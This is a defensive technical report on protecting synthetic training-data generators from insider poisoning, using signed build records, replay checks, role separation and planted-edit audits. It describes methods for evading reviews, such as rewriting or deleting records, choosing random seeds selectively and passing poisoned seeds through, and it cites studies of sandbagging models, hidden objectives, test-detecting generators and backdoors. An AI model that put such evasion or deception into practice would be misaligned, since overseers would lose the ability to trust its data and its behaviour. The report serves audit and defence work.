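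Each new batch has new seed inputs, so the last row changes. The developer doesn't have to repeat the whole review, but someone should check the new mix of topics before approving the new row.

A developer can't hash the weights of a model that another company hosts, so the manifest can record only the model's name, version and the date. The developer can run a fixed set of prompts before and after each batch and apply the two-sample tests for hosted models. These tests detect large updates better than small ones. If a generator writes much of the data for a training stage, a model whose weights the developer holds is safer. Banerjee and Aarne recommend checking periodically that a running model still matches its reference hash, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel.

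### Signed build records

The developer needs evidence of what actually ran, because a manifest only describes what should run. Two open standards, in-toto and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), provide a format for this evidence. in-toto specifies how to make verifiable claims about how software was produced. SLSA defines levels of protection and a standard claim for a finished build. Its version 1.2, announced in November 2025, added requirements for writing and reviewing source code (SLSA, 2025). An update notice on GitLab lists version 1.2.0 of in-toto's attestation framework, while in-toto's *Specifications* page still gives 1.0 as the stable version.

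In-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines a statement that lists the files it applies to and the hash of each. The SLSA claim inside the statement records the kind of build, the settings chosen outside the system, the files the build used, and the service that ran it. For a generator, the statement applies to the finished dataset, the outside settings are the manifest's hash and the batch number, and the service is the runner, which starts production jobs.

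If the job could sign its own record, an insider could run the rejected prompt and sign a record naming the approved one. At the second and third of SLSA's three build levels, the controlling service writes and signs the record, and the job contributes at most the hash of its output. The third level also isolates jobs so that they can't reach the signing key or interfere with each other.

SLSA's third level requires a complete list of outside settings but only a "best effort" list of the files the build used. This is too weak for generators, because those files include the model weights and the seed inputs, which determine most of the output. The developer should require a complete list of these files too.

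The training job can then refuse any data that lacks a matching record:

1. It computes the dataset's hash and looks for a record that contains it.
2. It checks that the runner's key signed the record.
3. It checks that the manifest is on the list of approved manifests.
4. It rejects the data if the record includes a setting that the manifest doesn't.
5. If another program merged, cleaned or shuffled the data after generation, it repeats these checks on that program's record and on every file the program read.

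The fifth step depends on what Banerjee and Aarne call transformation logging, a record of every filter and modification applied to the data. They recommend it mainly so that investigators can trace poisoned data after an incident. If the training job also checks the log, it can reject data with a missing entry before training on it.

Banerjee and Aarne also recommend recording which model generated each synthetic sample, which they call critical for preventing subliminal learning. If one of several teacher models turns out to be compromised, these labels also let a developer delete only that teacher's records. Without them, the developer may have to discard the whole dataset.

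The list of approved manifests needs protection too, because an insider who can add an entry can bypass the checks. SLSA recommends that two people approve every change to such a list.

### What a signature cannot prove

A valid record shows only that the holder of the runner's key claims that a certain manifest produced a certain file. The approved version could still be harmful. For example, Volkswagen could have validly signed the software it used to cheat on emissions tests. SLSA's draft *Source integrity threats* does not cover a producer who deliberately submits bad code through the proper process, or two trusted people who collude.

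The runner may also be compromised. In the SolarWinds attack, according to SLSA, intruders got into the build platform and installed a program that added malicious behaviour during each build, so reviewing the source code would not have revealed it. A valid build can also copy a file from input to output, which means an insider could write poisoned records in advance, add them to the seed inputs, and have the generator pass them through. Someone has to inspect the inputs too, because the hash of the input set would still be correct.

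### Checking the production data

The reviewer can catch many of these problems by regenerating part of the finished batch:

1. The runner finishes the batch and sends its hash to the reviewer.
2. The reviewer draws a random sample of seed inputs.
3. The reviewer runs the approved version on those inputs and compares the results with the stored records.

As in the review, the draw comes last so that an insider can't work around it, and the hash would reveal any later change to a record.

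If the insider restored the rejected sentences for the whole batch, nearly every answer would differ, and checking a handful of inputs would be enough to detect the change. A more careful insider might wait until generation ends and rewrite only 400 supplier answers to name Northvale, which would also raise Northvale's share from 22% to 30%. If the approved version always reproduces its own answers exactly, a single mismatch would expose the rewriting. By the rule for rare records, the reviewer needs to sample about 7,500 of the million inputs for a 95% chance of drawing at least one of the 400, or about 36 if they sample only supplier requests.

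With exact replay, a small shift in something common shows up as bad records that can each be recognised, so this test needs far fewer supplier answers than the earlier ones.

The reviewer should sample inputs rather than finished records, because an insider can also delete answers. Deleting 1,333 of the 3,900 supplier answers that name other firms raises Northvale's share to 30%, and every remaining record still replays perfectly. If the reviewer samples about 2,250 inputs and checks that each has either a record or a logged reason for not having one, there is a 95% chance that the sample includes at least one whose answer was deleted.

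Regeneration can also expose a generator that detects tests. If it classifies the rerun as a test, it gives clean answers that don't match the stored ones. If it classifies the rerun as production, the answers match, but Northvale's share is higher in the batch than in the review. The reviewer should therefore compare the batch with both the rerun and the original test results.

### Why exact replay often fails

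A writing model can give different outputs in identical runs even at temperature zero, as the judges did. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains the main cause. In the company's test, 1,000 identical runs at temperature zero produced 80 different outputs, according to Morph's 2026 page of the same title.

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so rounding can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because rounding removes each 0.4 in turn, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A program that always added in the same order would still get the same result every time, but a server processes many requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order. Willison (2025) quotes the company as saying that most systems give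 varying results because their load, and therefore their batch size, varies.

When two words are almost equally likely, even these tiny differences can change which one the model outputs. Every later word depends on that one, so two answers that start the same can end up quite different.

Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by rewriting the calculations so that the order of additions doesn't depend on the batch size, after which all the runs matched. The fix makes models slower. Morph, which sells a code-editing model, puts the overhead at about 34%, though that will depend on the model and hardware. A developer would have to use the slower calculations for the whole batch, because nobody knows beforehand which inputs the reviewer will draw.

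Some developers may want repeatable inference anyway. Reinforcement learning often assumes that the model being trained wrote the answers it learns from, and numerical differences between the software that generates the answers and the software that trains the model break that assumption. Lecture slides from UNC Charlotte summarise experiments in which these differences made training unstable without a correction, but training was stable when inference was repeatable.

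### Replay that tolerates rounding

Suppose a developer uses ordinary inference, and 10% of honest answers fail to replay exactly. The sample of 7,500 inputs then produces about 750 harmless mismatches and 3 rewritten answers. Reading all the mismatches would take more than six hours and still wouldn't reveal which answers the insider rewrote.

The reviewer can do better by checking one word at a time. To choose a word, a model's software can draw a random number between 0 and 1. Say the approved version has a 22% chance of naming Northvale at a particular point in an answer. It names Northvale if the number is below 0.22 and another firm otherwise. Rounding might move that boundary to 0.221. If the saved random number is 0.62 and the stored answer says "Northvale", rounding can't explain the mismatch.

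For each word, the reviewer gives the approved model the stored text up to that point and checks whether the saved random number could have produced the next word. Because the model always continues from the stored text, one harmless mismatch doesn't affect the rest of the check. Harmless mismatches occur only when the random number is very close to a boundary, so the reviewer can ignore mismatches there and investigate the rest.

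An insider could still cheat by choosing the random seeds. If each attempt has a 22% chance of naming Northvale, getting an answer that does takes between four and five tries on average, and that answer passes the check because the tested generator did produce it. The seed for each record should therefore come from a fixed formula, such as a hash of the manifest, the record's number and a random value that the reviewer draws after approval. The runner should also log how many times it ran each input.

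### When the reviewer can compare only rates

For a hosted model, the reviewer usually has neither the random numbers nor the weights, and can only compare the production data with a fresh run of the approved version, using the difference between two runs of the same version as a baseline. This comparison needs fewer new records than the original review because the production records already exist. If the reviewer uses all 5,000 supplier answers from the batch, about 220 new answers from the approved version are enough for 80% power to detect a rise from 22% to 30%.

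But the comparison has the weaknesses of any test of rates. With the same 220 answers, it would detect a rise of 3 points less than one time in five. It would almost certainly miss 250 added records with a backdoor, unless a reader or a program recognised one of them. If the provider has updated the hosted model since the batch was generated, the approved version no longer exists, so a difference may have nothing to do with the insider. If the developer can't use a self-hosted model, it should regenerate a sample within hours of the batch.

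### Who holds which permission

None of these checks helps if one person controls all of them. SLSA lists the case of a contractor at the cryptocurrency project SushiSwap who had access to the code and added a change that redirected money to themselves. A second reviewer could have caught it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend multi-party authorisation for datasets as well as filters, and the developer could apply it to the whole generator like this:

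| Role | May | May not |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Propose edits and try them on open probes | See held-out probes, approve edits or start production jobs |
| Tester | Draw inputs, hold the probes and run the review | Edit the generator or change the decision rule |
| Approver | Add a tested manifest to the approved list, together with the tester | Write edits or alter test results |
| Runner (a service) | Run approved manifests and sign records | Accept settings from outside the manifest |
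| Auditor | Sample finished batches and block them | Edit the generator or its records |

On a small team, the tester can also be the auditor, so the arrangement needs three people and one service. Administrators who can log in to the runner's machines could bypass the arrangement, so changing the runner should also require two people.

At the highest level of SLSA's *Source* requirements, two trusted people have to agree to each change, and they have to review it again if the author alters it during the review. An approval also applies to only one context, so a prompt approved for generating cooking questions would need a new review before anyone used it to generate supplier requests.

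An edit by an AI agent needs two human reviewers. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, and it allows exceptions for trusted robots only if no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. A coding agent that follows an engineer's instructions fails that condition. If the engineer then approves the agent's edit, one person has both written and approved it.

### The cost in speed and a rule for urgent edits

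Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of their measures impose significant "productivity taxes" that discourage companies from adopting them. They also recommend separating the teams that work on different filters, but warn that this could make the filters worse and leave only a few people who understand the whole pipeline.

The amount of computing is easier to estimate. A review that runs 60,000 inputs through the old version twice and the new version once produces 180,000 records. That is 18% of a million-record batch, but under 2% of the total if the new version writes ten batches. The 34% overhead for repeatable inference applies to every batch, so checking word by word is probably a better use of computing for most developers.

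Waiting annoys people more than the cost of computing does. OWASP's *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, a set of conference slides, warns that in the short loops where developers rebuild code repeatedly, "every second becomes political". The developer can avoid most of the waiting by letting engineers generate unsigned data and train small models on it as often as they like, as long as no production training job accepts that data.

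Urgent edits need a rule that the developer sets in advance, because an insider can always claim to be in a hurry. It could be as follows:

- Anyone on the team may stop the generator.
- Any two people may return it to the last approved manifest without new tests.
- If the problem needs a new edit, two people other than its author may let it run for up to seven days. The runner marks all the resulting records as provisional, and production training jobs refuse them.
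- If the edit passes the full review within those seven days, the auditor removes the mark. Otherwise the developer deletes the records and generates them again.

This works because developers can usually store synthetic data before training on it. If the edit fails, the developer loses at most a week of computing. A judge that scores answers during reinforcement learning is an exception, since its verdicts change the model immediately. In that case, the developer should restore the old judge or pause the training.

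The runner has to enforce the rule itself, or somebody can ignore it, as happened with the change to Grok's prompt. The next ordinary edit should be compared with the last fully approved version, even if an urgent version has run since. Similarly, under SLSA, an organisation whose control lapses can't claim that its protection was continuous and has to establish it again from a new revision.

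## Measuring the review with planted edits

Every power calculation so far assumes that reviewers choose suitable slices, read flagged answers carefully and don't accept weak excuses. A developer can measure how often reviewers catch harmful edits by mixing planted edits, which are authorised harmful edits, in with ordinary ones. Nobody appears to have published such an exercise for a data generator. The nearest evidence comes from similar exercises on finished models and research projects, and from older work on software tests and crack inspection.

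### Running the exercise

The exercise needs an attack team, the usual reviewers and a key holder who belongs to neither group:

1. A senior manager authorises the exercise in writing and limits its length and the number of edits.
2. The attack team writes edits on a copy of the generator. Each has an ordinary declared purpose, which it fulfils, and a harmful side change.
3. The key holder measures each side change on a large sample and records the edit's hash, effect and size in a time-stamped key.
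4. The key holder adds the edit's manifest to a list that the production runner always refuses.
5. Engineers who have agreed to help submit the planted edits under their own names, among their honest ones.
6. The reviewers carry out their normal review and record their decision, their reasons and the hours they spent.
7. The key holder then tells them whether the edit was planted, and deletes any records it produced.

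The block is in place before submission, so a planted edit can't reach training even if every reviewer approves it. The time-stamped key also stops a real insider from claiming afterwards that an attack was only a test. Banerjee and Aarne recommend running attacks on replica pipelines, though they concede that a replica is less realistic, because an attack on a real training run could corrupt the model and waste millions of dollars of computing.

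Measuring each planted edit's effect first keeps the ones that do nothing out of the score. Software engineers have the same problem in mutation testing, where a program puts small deliberate faults in code and engineers count how many the tests catch. Some of these faults don't change what the code does, so no test could catch them, and engineers have to leave them out of the count. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar rule in the UK AI Security Institute's exercise. The attackers trained models to hide their abilities in tests, and each of these models had to score at least 10 points better when given a password, which proved it was hiding something.

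The key should describe each edit by what it does to the data, so that the developer can compare results across very different edits:

| Type of effect | Measure of size |
|---|---|
| A common recommendation becomes more common | Rise in percentage points within the affected slice |
| A new kind of bad record appears | Bad records per million |
| A judge favours one side | Net flips towards that side per hundred pairs |
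| The mix of inputs changes | Change in the favoured topic's share |
| Harm appears only in a rare situation | Share of inputs in that situation, and the change within it |

### What counts as a catch

A reviewer might block a planted edit for the wrong reason, for example because the answers did not get short enough. The author would then fix the length and resubmit the edit without removing the harm. The score should therefore distinguish edits that reviewers only blocked from edits where they also identified the side change.

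These two scores can differ a lot. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found this in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, the closest published exercise. One researcher ran AI safety experiments honestly, then repeated most of them while secretly steering them to a wrong conclusion. This produced 10 honest projects and 12 sabotaged ones. Twenty-five auditors did 104 audits, with 90 minutes for each. They had AI assistants, the code and logs of the work, and could rerun experiments.

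The auditors did little better than guessing. When a random audit of a sabotaged project was compared with a random audit of an honest one, the auditor was more suspicious of the sabotaged project 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The 95% interval runs from 37% to 77%. The auditors fully identified a planted flaw in only 17% of their opportunities, even though they had five guesses per project. In one case, an auditor named the flaw but still thought the project was probably honest.

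The human auditors together missed nearly half of the 33 planted flaws, and finding one flaw didn't mean finding the rest. In one project, all five auditors noticed the same major flaw, but none noticed the other two. A planted edit with two side changes should therefore count as two opportunities for detection.

More time may have helped slightly. The 59% figure was 51% after 30 minutes and 56% after 60, but the improvement could be chance. A developer can record reviewers' opinions at similar intervals to see whether longer reviews are worth the delay. The developer can also have two people review the same planted edit separately. Taking the better of two audits for each flaw raised Shenoy and colleagues' average identification score from 21.9% to 33.9%. That score gives half credit for a partial answer. A developer would get this gain only if someone could tell which of the two diagnoses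 was right.

### False alarms on honest edits

A team that blocks everything catches every planted edit, so the exercise also has to count the honest edits that reviewers block. If they block 12 of 200, the false-alarm rate is 6%, with a 95% interval from about 3.5% to 10%. But some of those 12 may contain a real side change that their authors never noticed, so someone has to investigate each one before counting it as a false alarm.

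The attack team can also write decoys, which are harmless edits that look suspicious. Taylor and colleagues used them to penalize defenders who flagged too much. The defenders had 160 hours to classify five models. They got only one right, because they flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the two harmful ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got two right. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that ten models and one team of defenders are too few to estimate a detection rate, but a test with only harmful models would not have shown that the defenders flagged harmless ones. A developer should report false alarms on decoys separately, because ordinary edits rarely look so suspicious.

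False alarms matter more when harmful edits are rare. At a threshold of 50% suspicion, Shenoy and colleagues' auditors flagged 30 of 55 audits of sabotaged projects and 17 of 49 audits of honest ones. If only 1% of projects contained sabotage and these rates stayed the same, about 1.6% of flags would be correct. If 1% of edits were harmful, and a review blocked 80% of those and 5% of harmless ones, only about 14% of its blocks would be correct. So many false alarms are tolerable if a block leads to a retest, but not if it leads to an accusation.

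### How many planted edits the score needs

Suppose reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted edits. The detection rate is 80%, but the 95% Wilson interval, which suits small samples, runs from about 58% to 92%. The developer can't tell from this whether reviewers miss one harmful edit in twelve or two in five.

To claim at least 90% detection with 95% confidence, reviewers have to catch 29 planted edits without a miss. If their true detection rate were 90%, they would catch 29 in a row with probability 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%, which is just under the 5% limit. With 28 edits the probability is 5.2%, so 28 is too few. If reviewers miss one edit, they need to catch 45 out of 46 to support the same claim.

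The number 29 is familiar in aerospace, where inspectors look for cracks in metal parts. ASTM's *Data Points* describes a way to qualify inspectors based on finding 29 flaws out of 29, and NASA guidance cites a standard that requires 29 flawed specimens. A review with a true detection rate of 95% would pass a 29-out-of-29 test only about 23% of the time, so failing it doesn't show that the true rate is below 90%.

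### A curve of detection against size

A single detection rate also depends on which edits the attack team happened to plant. Suppose it plants 60 edits, each of which makes the generator recommend some charity, textbook or software library more often, in categories that no equivalence claim covers. The results might be:

| Rise in recommendations | Planted | Caught | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
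| 2 points | 12 | 1 | 9% |
| 4 points | 12 | 4 | 29% |
| 6 points | 12 | 7 | 62% |
| 8 points | 12 | 10 | 87% |
| 10 points | 12 | 12 | 96% |

Overall, the reviewers caught 34 of the 60 planted edits, or 57%. They would have caught 100% if the team had planted only 10-point shifts, and 8% if it had planted only 2-point shifts.

The last column comes from logistic regression, which fits the probability of detection *p* to the size of the effect:

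ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −3.7 + 0.70 × size in points

The curve reaches 50% at a shift of 5.3 points and 90% at 8.4 points, though the sample is small and the 90% point could be as high as about 10. These figures give the developer information that the 57% figure doesn't, because an insider chooses the size of the shift. An insider who knows the curve will aim for 3 points, which the reviewers catch about 17% of the time. The developer can then work out what larger samples would require and plant new edits to see whether the larger samples move the curve.

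Crack inspectors work in the same way. *Standard Practice for Probability of Detection Analysis for Hit/Miss Data* describes this type of regression for finds and misses. According to AFGROW, a source on crack growth, NASA qualifies vendors at one fixed crack size, while many others, including the US Air Force, prefer the whole curve because it is more useful. The usual rule of thumb for such a curve is at least 60 targets. ENIQ's *Influence of Sample Size and Other Factors on Hit/Miss Probability of Detection* examines how much the number of targets matters.

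The sizes of the planted edits matter as well as their number. According to AFGROW, cracks that inspectors are almost certain to find, or almost certain to miss, add very little information. In the regression, an edit's contribution is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), so each 10-point edit in the table contributes about a seventh as much as a 6-point one. A small trial can show roughly at what size detection starts to fail, and the team can then plant most edits near that size. Each type of effect needs its own curve, because a review that finds small shifts in recommendations may still miss a rare backdoor.

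### Why reviewers miss rare targets

Sixty planted edits would be too many for a team that reviews 200 honest ones a year. Reviewers would soon expect a harmful edit every few days, which would change how they search.

In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people looked for a tool among other objects in cluttered images. When half the images contained a tool, they missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found a similar effect among working radiologists in 2013 by adding known cases to ordinary breast cancer screening. The radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers during screening, but only about 12% when half of the cases they read contained cancer. However, Fleck and Mitroff reported in 2007 that much of the effect disappeared when people could correct a hasty answer, which suggests that some misses happen when people see the target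 but respond too quickly.

All of this concerns pictures, and reading a list of flipped labels may be different. But harmful generator edits are probably much rarer than 1%, so a score from an exercise in which half the edits are harmful will probably overstate how well the reviewers do in real reviews. Shenoy and colleagues told their auditors to expect sabotage half the time, and the auditors still did badly.

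The developer can overcome the shortage of edits by scoring the software and the reviewers separately. A permutation test is just as sensitive when harmful edits are rare, so the developer can run the automated tests on all 60 planted edits in one batch, without hiding them among honest ones. To test the reviewers, it can plant perhaps ten edits a year among the 200 honest ones, including some that the software flags and some that it doesn't. Those ten show whether reviewers follow up a flag or explain it away.

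Planted edits may also make reviewers better. Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep finding rare ones afterwards. Airport X-ray machines similarly insert images of weapons into pictures of real bags. If the developer keeps planting edits all year, the improvement lasts and the score remains fair, whereas a score from planting that stops after a month describes reviewers who were more alert than usual.

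### What other auditing games found

In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective of exploiting known errors in the reward models that score answers. Four teams who knew nothing about the training then investigated the model. Three teams had its weights and training data, and they found the objective, partly by searching the data and partly by examining the model's internal features. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not find the objective.

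That result is encouraging for reviewing generator edits, because reviewers can read the data. But the game used only one model, the teams knew they were taking part in an auditing game, and the behaviour was fairly easy to spot once someone looked in the right place. Nobody can rerun the game with the same people either, because they now know the answer.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent that had no memory of earlier games. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools. One behaviour resembles that of a compromised generator, in that the model hides messages in its output only when it classifies its task as writing synthetic data. The agent identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access and 58.0% with the best tool. These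 figures are generous because the agent could make ten guesses per run.

Some tools made the agent worse. Its success rate fell to 30.9% when it could read summaries of conversations from another auditing program, because it relied on the summaries and asked the model fewer questions. A developer that adds a new test to its review could have the same problem if reviewers start to trust the test and stop reading the outputs. The developer might detect this by planting edits before and after adding the test, but would not detect it by measuring the test alone.

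The success rate also depended heavily on the method used to train the behaviour into the model. Averaged over all the tools, it ranged from 51.3% for the easiest method to 22.2% for the hardest. Planted edits should therefore come from several sources, or the score will mostly measure how difficult one method is.

### Filters and canary samples

Dataset filters also need testing. *Insider Training* (Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues, 2025), a study from the LASR Labs research programme that had not yet been peer reviewed, tested several filters against an attacker inside the developer's organisation. The defenders knew that the training data was meant to make answers shorter, but not that it was also meant to make a model favour either turkeys or the United Kingdom.

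They compared three filters with random removal of a tenth of the data. In one filter, a language model looked for suspicious themes and then for records that matched them. Another removed records containing unusually frequent words, and the last removed records whose embeddings lay closer to the rest of the suspect data than to a clean reference set. In three of the datasets, only some of the records were poisoned, and the filters removed these shares of them:

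| Filter | Turkeys | UK, purpose-written prompts | UK, existing prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 7% | 7% | 8% |
| Language model | 19% | 7% | 23% |
| Word frequency | 32% | 11% | 6% |
| Embeddings | 68% | 6% | 11% |

The filters wrongly removed at most 3% of clean records, except that the language model removed 16% in the last dataset. The first column may look so much better because turkeys are a rare subject in ordinary data and the United Kingdom is a common one. In two further datasets, where every record came from the attacker, no filter removed more than 16%, and filtering did not noticeably weaken the hidden preference. In the UK datasets in the table, filtering weakened the preference about as much as random removal did, so the filters would have looked effective without that control. A planted-edit exercise can use a similar control by estimating how many planted edits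 the reviewers would have caught if they had blocked the same number of edits at random.

Settings that work on one dataset can also fail on another. When Draganov and colleagues set the word-frequency filter to remove 10% of one clean dataset and then ran it on another, it removed 77.6%.

A filter that passes its trial can still get worse later, by accident or because an insider tampers with it. Banerjee and Aarne suggest canary testing, in which the developer regularly plants known malicious samples that the filter should catch. Suppose the approved filter catches 95% of a certain kind of canary, and the developer puts 100 of them into each batch and raises an alarm if more than 10 get through. A filter that still catches 95% will trigger the alarm in about 1% of batches, and one that now catches only 80% will trigger it in more than 99%.

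Canaries need the same secrecy as held-out probes, because an insider who knew them could build a filter that catches canaries and little else. The key holder also has to remove any canaries that pass the review. As a safeguard, the training job can reject every file that contains a record on the key holder's list.

### Letting attackers and defenders take turns

A score from one year's planted edits soon goes out of date, since attackers and defenders both learn. In a January 2026 note that it calls rough, Forethought proposed a cycle. The defenders choose their best methods and freeze them. The attackers then try to beat those methods, gaining more advantages, such as more poisoned data or the chance to practise against the defences, until they succeed. They freeze the successful attack, and the defenders improve their methods until they catch it reliably. Then the attackers start again.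 If the defenders can't win, the organisers give them an extra advantage, such as secrecy about how their filters work, and see whether that is enough.

Holding one side fixed shows which change made the difference. For a generator, the attackers might start beating the review only after practising against its slices. If they fail once the slices are secret, the developer has evidence that secrecy is worthwhile.

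Banerjee and Aarne would reverse this order, first giving attackers full access and knowledge of the defences, then taking advantages away in later rounds until the defenders win. Their order suits a developer that wants to know how much protection it needs, while Forethought's finds the easiest attack that works. In either order, the defenders eventually fit their tests to the attacks they have seen, so the developer should take its official score from new edits by people who took no part in these rounds.

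### Consent

In 2021 a dispute over the Linux kernel showed what can happen when reviewers are tested without their agreement. Researchers at the University of Minnesota had sent the kernel's maintainers deliberately flawed patches to see whether reviewers would accept them. The researchers said they had prevented any flawed patch from entering the code, and the university's ethics board had decided that the study was not human research. The maintainers objected that they had been made experimental subjects without consent and had lost time to the study. A leading maintainer banned the university from contributing, and volunteers rechecked hundreds of its earlier patches. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper.

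A developer can get consent without spoiling the test by asking reviewers to agree to unannounced planted edits over the coming year. It should also promise to judge the process rather than individual reviewers, since people who fear for their jobs will block anything unusual. The engineers who lend their names to the edits need protection too. If a reviewer reports one of them to the security team, the key holder has to step in within hours and clear the engineer's name with everyone who heard the accusation.

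### Whether planted edits resemble real attacks

The attack team can plant only the edits it thinks of, and an insider may think of others. Mutation testing faces the same objection, which Just and colleagues examined in 2014 using 357 real faults from five Java programs. For 73% of the faults, tests that caught common kinds of artificial fault also tended to catch the real one, but 17% had no artificial counterpart. An insider is a worse case than an ordinary programming mistake because an insider looks for whatever the tests leave out.

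Insiders can also abandon any edit that seems likely to fail. Shenoy and colleagues had their saboteur rate, before seeing the results, how easily auditors would catch each attack. No human or AI auditor identified a flaw in the two attacks the saboteur rated hardest to catch. That is a very small sample, and auditors were no less suspicious of those projects overall. Still, a developer should ask the attack team for such ratings and separately report the detection rate for the third of edits rated hardest to catch, since those are the ones an insider would submit.

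To make the planted edits less predictable, the developer can recruit attackers from the engineers who maintain the generator, let them try out wordings in private as an insider would, and reward them for every edit that gets past the review. It can also plant copies of real accidents, such as the training reward that taught OpenAI's models to mention goblins.

Planted edits aren't a random sample of real attacks, so a detection rate of 90% doesn't mean that reviewers would catch nine insiders in ten. A low rate is easier to interpret, because reviewers who miss half of the edits their own colleagues thought of have no reason to expect better results against someone who has spent months studying the review.
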